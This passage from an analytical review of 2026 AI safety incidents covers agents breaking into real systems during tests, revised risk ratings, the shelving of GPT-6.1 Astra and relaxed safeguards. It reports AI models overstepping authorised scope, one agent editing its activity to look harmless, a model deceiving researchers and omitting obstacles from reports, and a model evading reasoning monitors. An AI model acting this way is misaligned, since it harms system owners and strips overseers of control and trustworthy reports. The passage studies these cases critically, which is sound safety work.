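| Contact between agents | Extensive | None found | Some |
| Main change to testing | Monitoring of models' reasoning in all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | New tests for the behaviours seen, and requirements for outside partners | Staff must justify internet access, and software watches tests as they run |

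AISI explained that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This explanation applies to all three organisations to some extent. An expiry date on AISI's original decision would have forced someone to reconsider it.

### How the judgements changed

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models seemed to mistake the real internet for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model stopped when it recognised that a target was real.

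In September Anthropic withdrew much of this, after its researchers reran the models from different points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself carried on in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and that some had been reckless. It also regretted relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

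In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly the same conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

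Some of the evidence for the higher rating already existed when Anthropic chose the lower one. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January 2026. Anthropic did not find the incident until August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A company that rates a risk as very low should therefore explain how thoroughly it has searched its records.

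### What the incidents confirm

The incidents show that agents will sometimes attack real systems when they have a very hard hacking task, a route to the internet and none of the usual safeguards. They are much weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So the judgement about how safely developers could test models before release needed the most revision.

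Many people also fear that AI systems will permanently escape human control. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". This is clearly true of unauthorised break-ins, but a lasting loss of control would require several further steps.

Suppose someone had put the chance of agents breaking out of their limits at one in 10, and the combined chance of all the later steps at one in 1,000. Their estimate for the whole catastrophe would have been one in 10,000. After the summer of 2026 the first step is close to certain, at least under test conditions, so the estimate rises tenfold, to one in 1,000. It still depends almost entirely on later steps that nobody has observed, such as the agents surviving attempts to shut them down.

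The incidents provide some evidence about later steps. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated, pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. But some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought access that would be useful to the group. When someone publicly challenged the agent in AISI's most serious case, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

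Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that the company's models had no dangerous, coherent goals and were misaligned only in limited, context-dependent ways. Anthropic's own incidents largely fit that description, but they also show that a model with no goal beyond its task can do real damage. Raising the rating from "very low" to "low" therefore seems right, but the terms are so vague that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's estimate doubled or rose tenfold.

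### Studies of models that developers have replaced

Careful studies take so long that they often describe models few people still use. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 and published it in 2026. By the time Anthropic explained what Mythos 5 had done, the company already had Mythos 5.1 to test. If a developer releases a model every four months, a study that takes a year will describe a model three generations old.

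A finding that a model could do something usually applies to its successors, which are likely to be at least as capable, but a finding that it could not do something doesn't. The results for people working without a model also stay useful for longer. Researchers could compare a newer model's users with the internet-only group in the laboratory trial, provided the tasks and the kind of participant stayed the same.

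The rate of misbehaviour in one model is a poor guide to the rate in another. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Safety can also get worse from one model to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in early tests the GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules.

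Developers can shorten the delay by running a quick version of an old test on both the old and new models. If the new model does much better, the old result no longer puts an upper bound on the risk. If the two perform alike, the old result probably still holds, unless both got the maximum score on the quick test or the new model is better at recognising when it is being tested.

### When developers relax a precaution

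Developers rarely announce that they have relaxed a precaution, and in the clearest cases from 2026 nobody had shown that the danger was absent. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a broad filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, which let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have. In August it narrowed the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Everyday health questions now mostly reach Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic still believed that Fable 5 could significantly help an attacker, but it relaxed the precaution because it had built a more accurate filter.

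The US government also replaced a very disruptive safeguard with a narrower one. In June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns (Fortune, 2026). It lifted them at the end of the month after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic added a filter, which government researchers tested, and acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless coding requests.

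Precautions may persist because they suppress the evidence that would justify lifting them. If a filter blocks every dangerous biology question, the absence of attacks shows little about what the model could have done without the filter. Staff also have a personal reason to keep a safeguard, since people would blame them for an attack that followed its removal, but nobody could identify a patient whose treatment came late because the safeguard stayed in place. A better reason to keep a safeguard is that safeguards become less burdensome as they improve, so keeping one can make sense even after the developer lowers its estimate of the danger.

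Commercial pressure pushes the other way. OpenAI first released Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, to a limited set of customers in September 2026. By late October it was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, also at the Critical level, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users for tasks such as invoice processing. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that Terra kept Astra's protections. But OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a test of professional work at a tenth of the price per token. If Terra were also as useful to attackers as Astra, a budget that once paid for ten attempts to get past the safeguards would now pay for a hundred. With the two illustrative layers described earlier, an attacker's chance of success would then rise from 4% to 35%, even though the safeguards had not changed.

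OpenAI became more cautious in November. Its tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could turn recently disclosed browser flaws into working attacks in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that the company tightened its default restrictions, although this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The clearest lapses of 2026 came from neglect. For example, Anthropic left its filters off on contractors' platforms, and AISI left an old decision about internet access in place.

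### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off with laziness, since a model that gives up less easily may also be more willing to overstep. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

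In August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because its tests could not rule out a dangerous ability. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the tests found a fault. A developer can try to correct a fault and run the same test again, so it knows what would justify a release. When a test is inconclusive, retraining the model may not help, and the developer needs a better test or safeguards that would work even if the danger were real. A developer can also defend a delay more easily when it has found a fault, because critics can examine the result.

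OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI had corrected the fault. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had cited a similar problem as one of its two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

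GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A good result from this model is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from its predecessor. OpenAI could help outsiders judge the change by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's and GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for staying within scope and reporting honestly, and the score it required.
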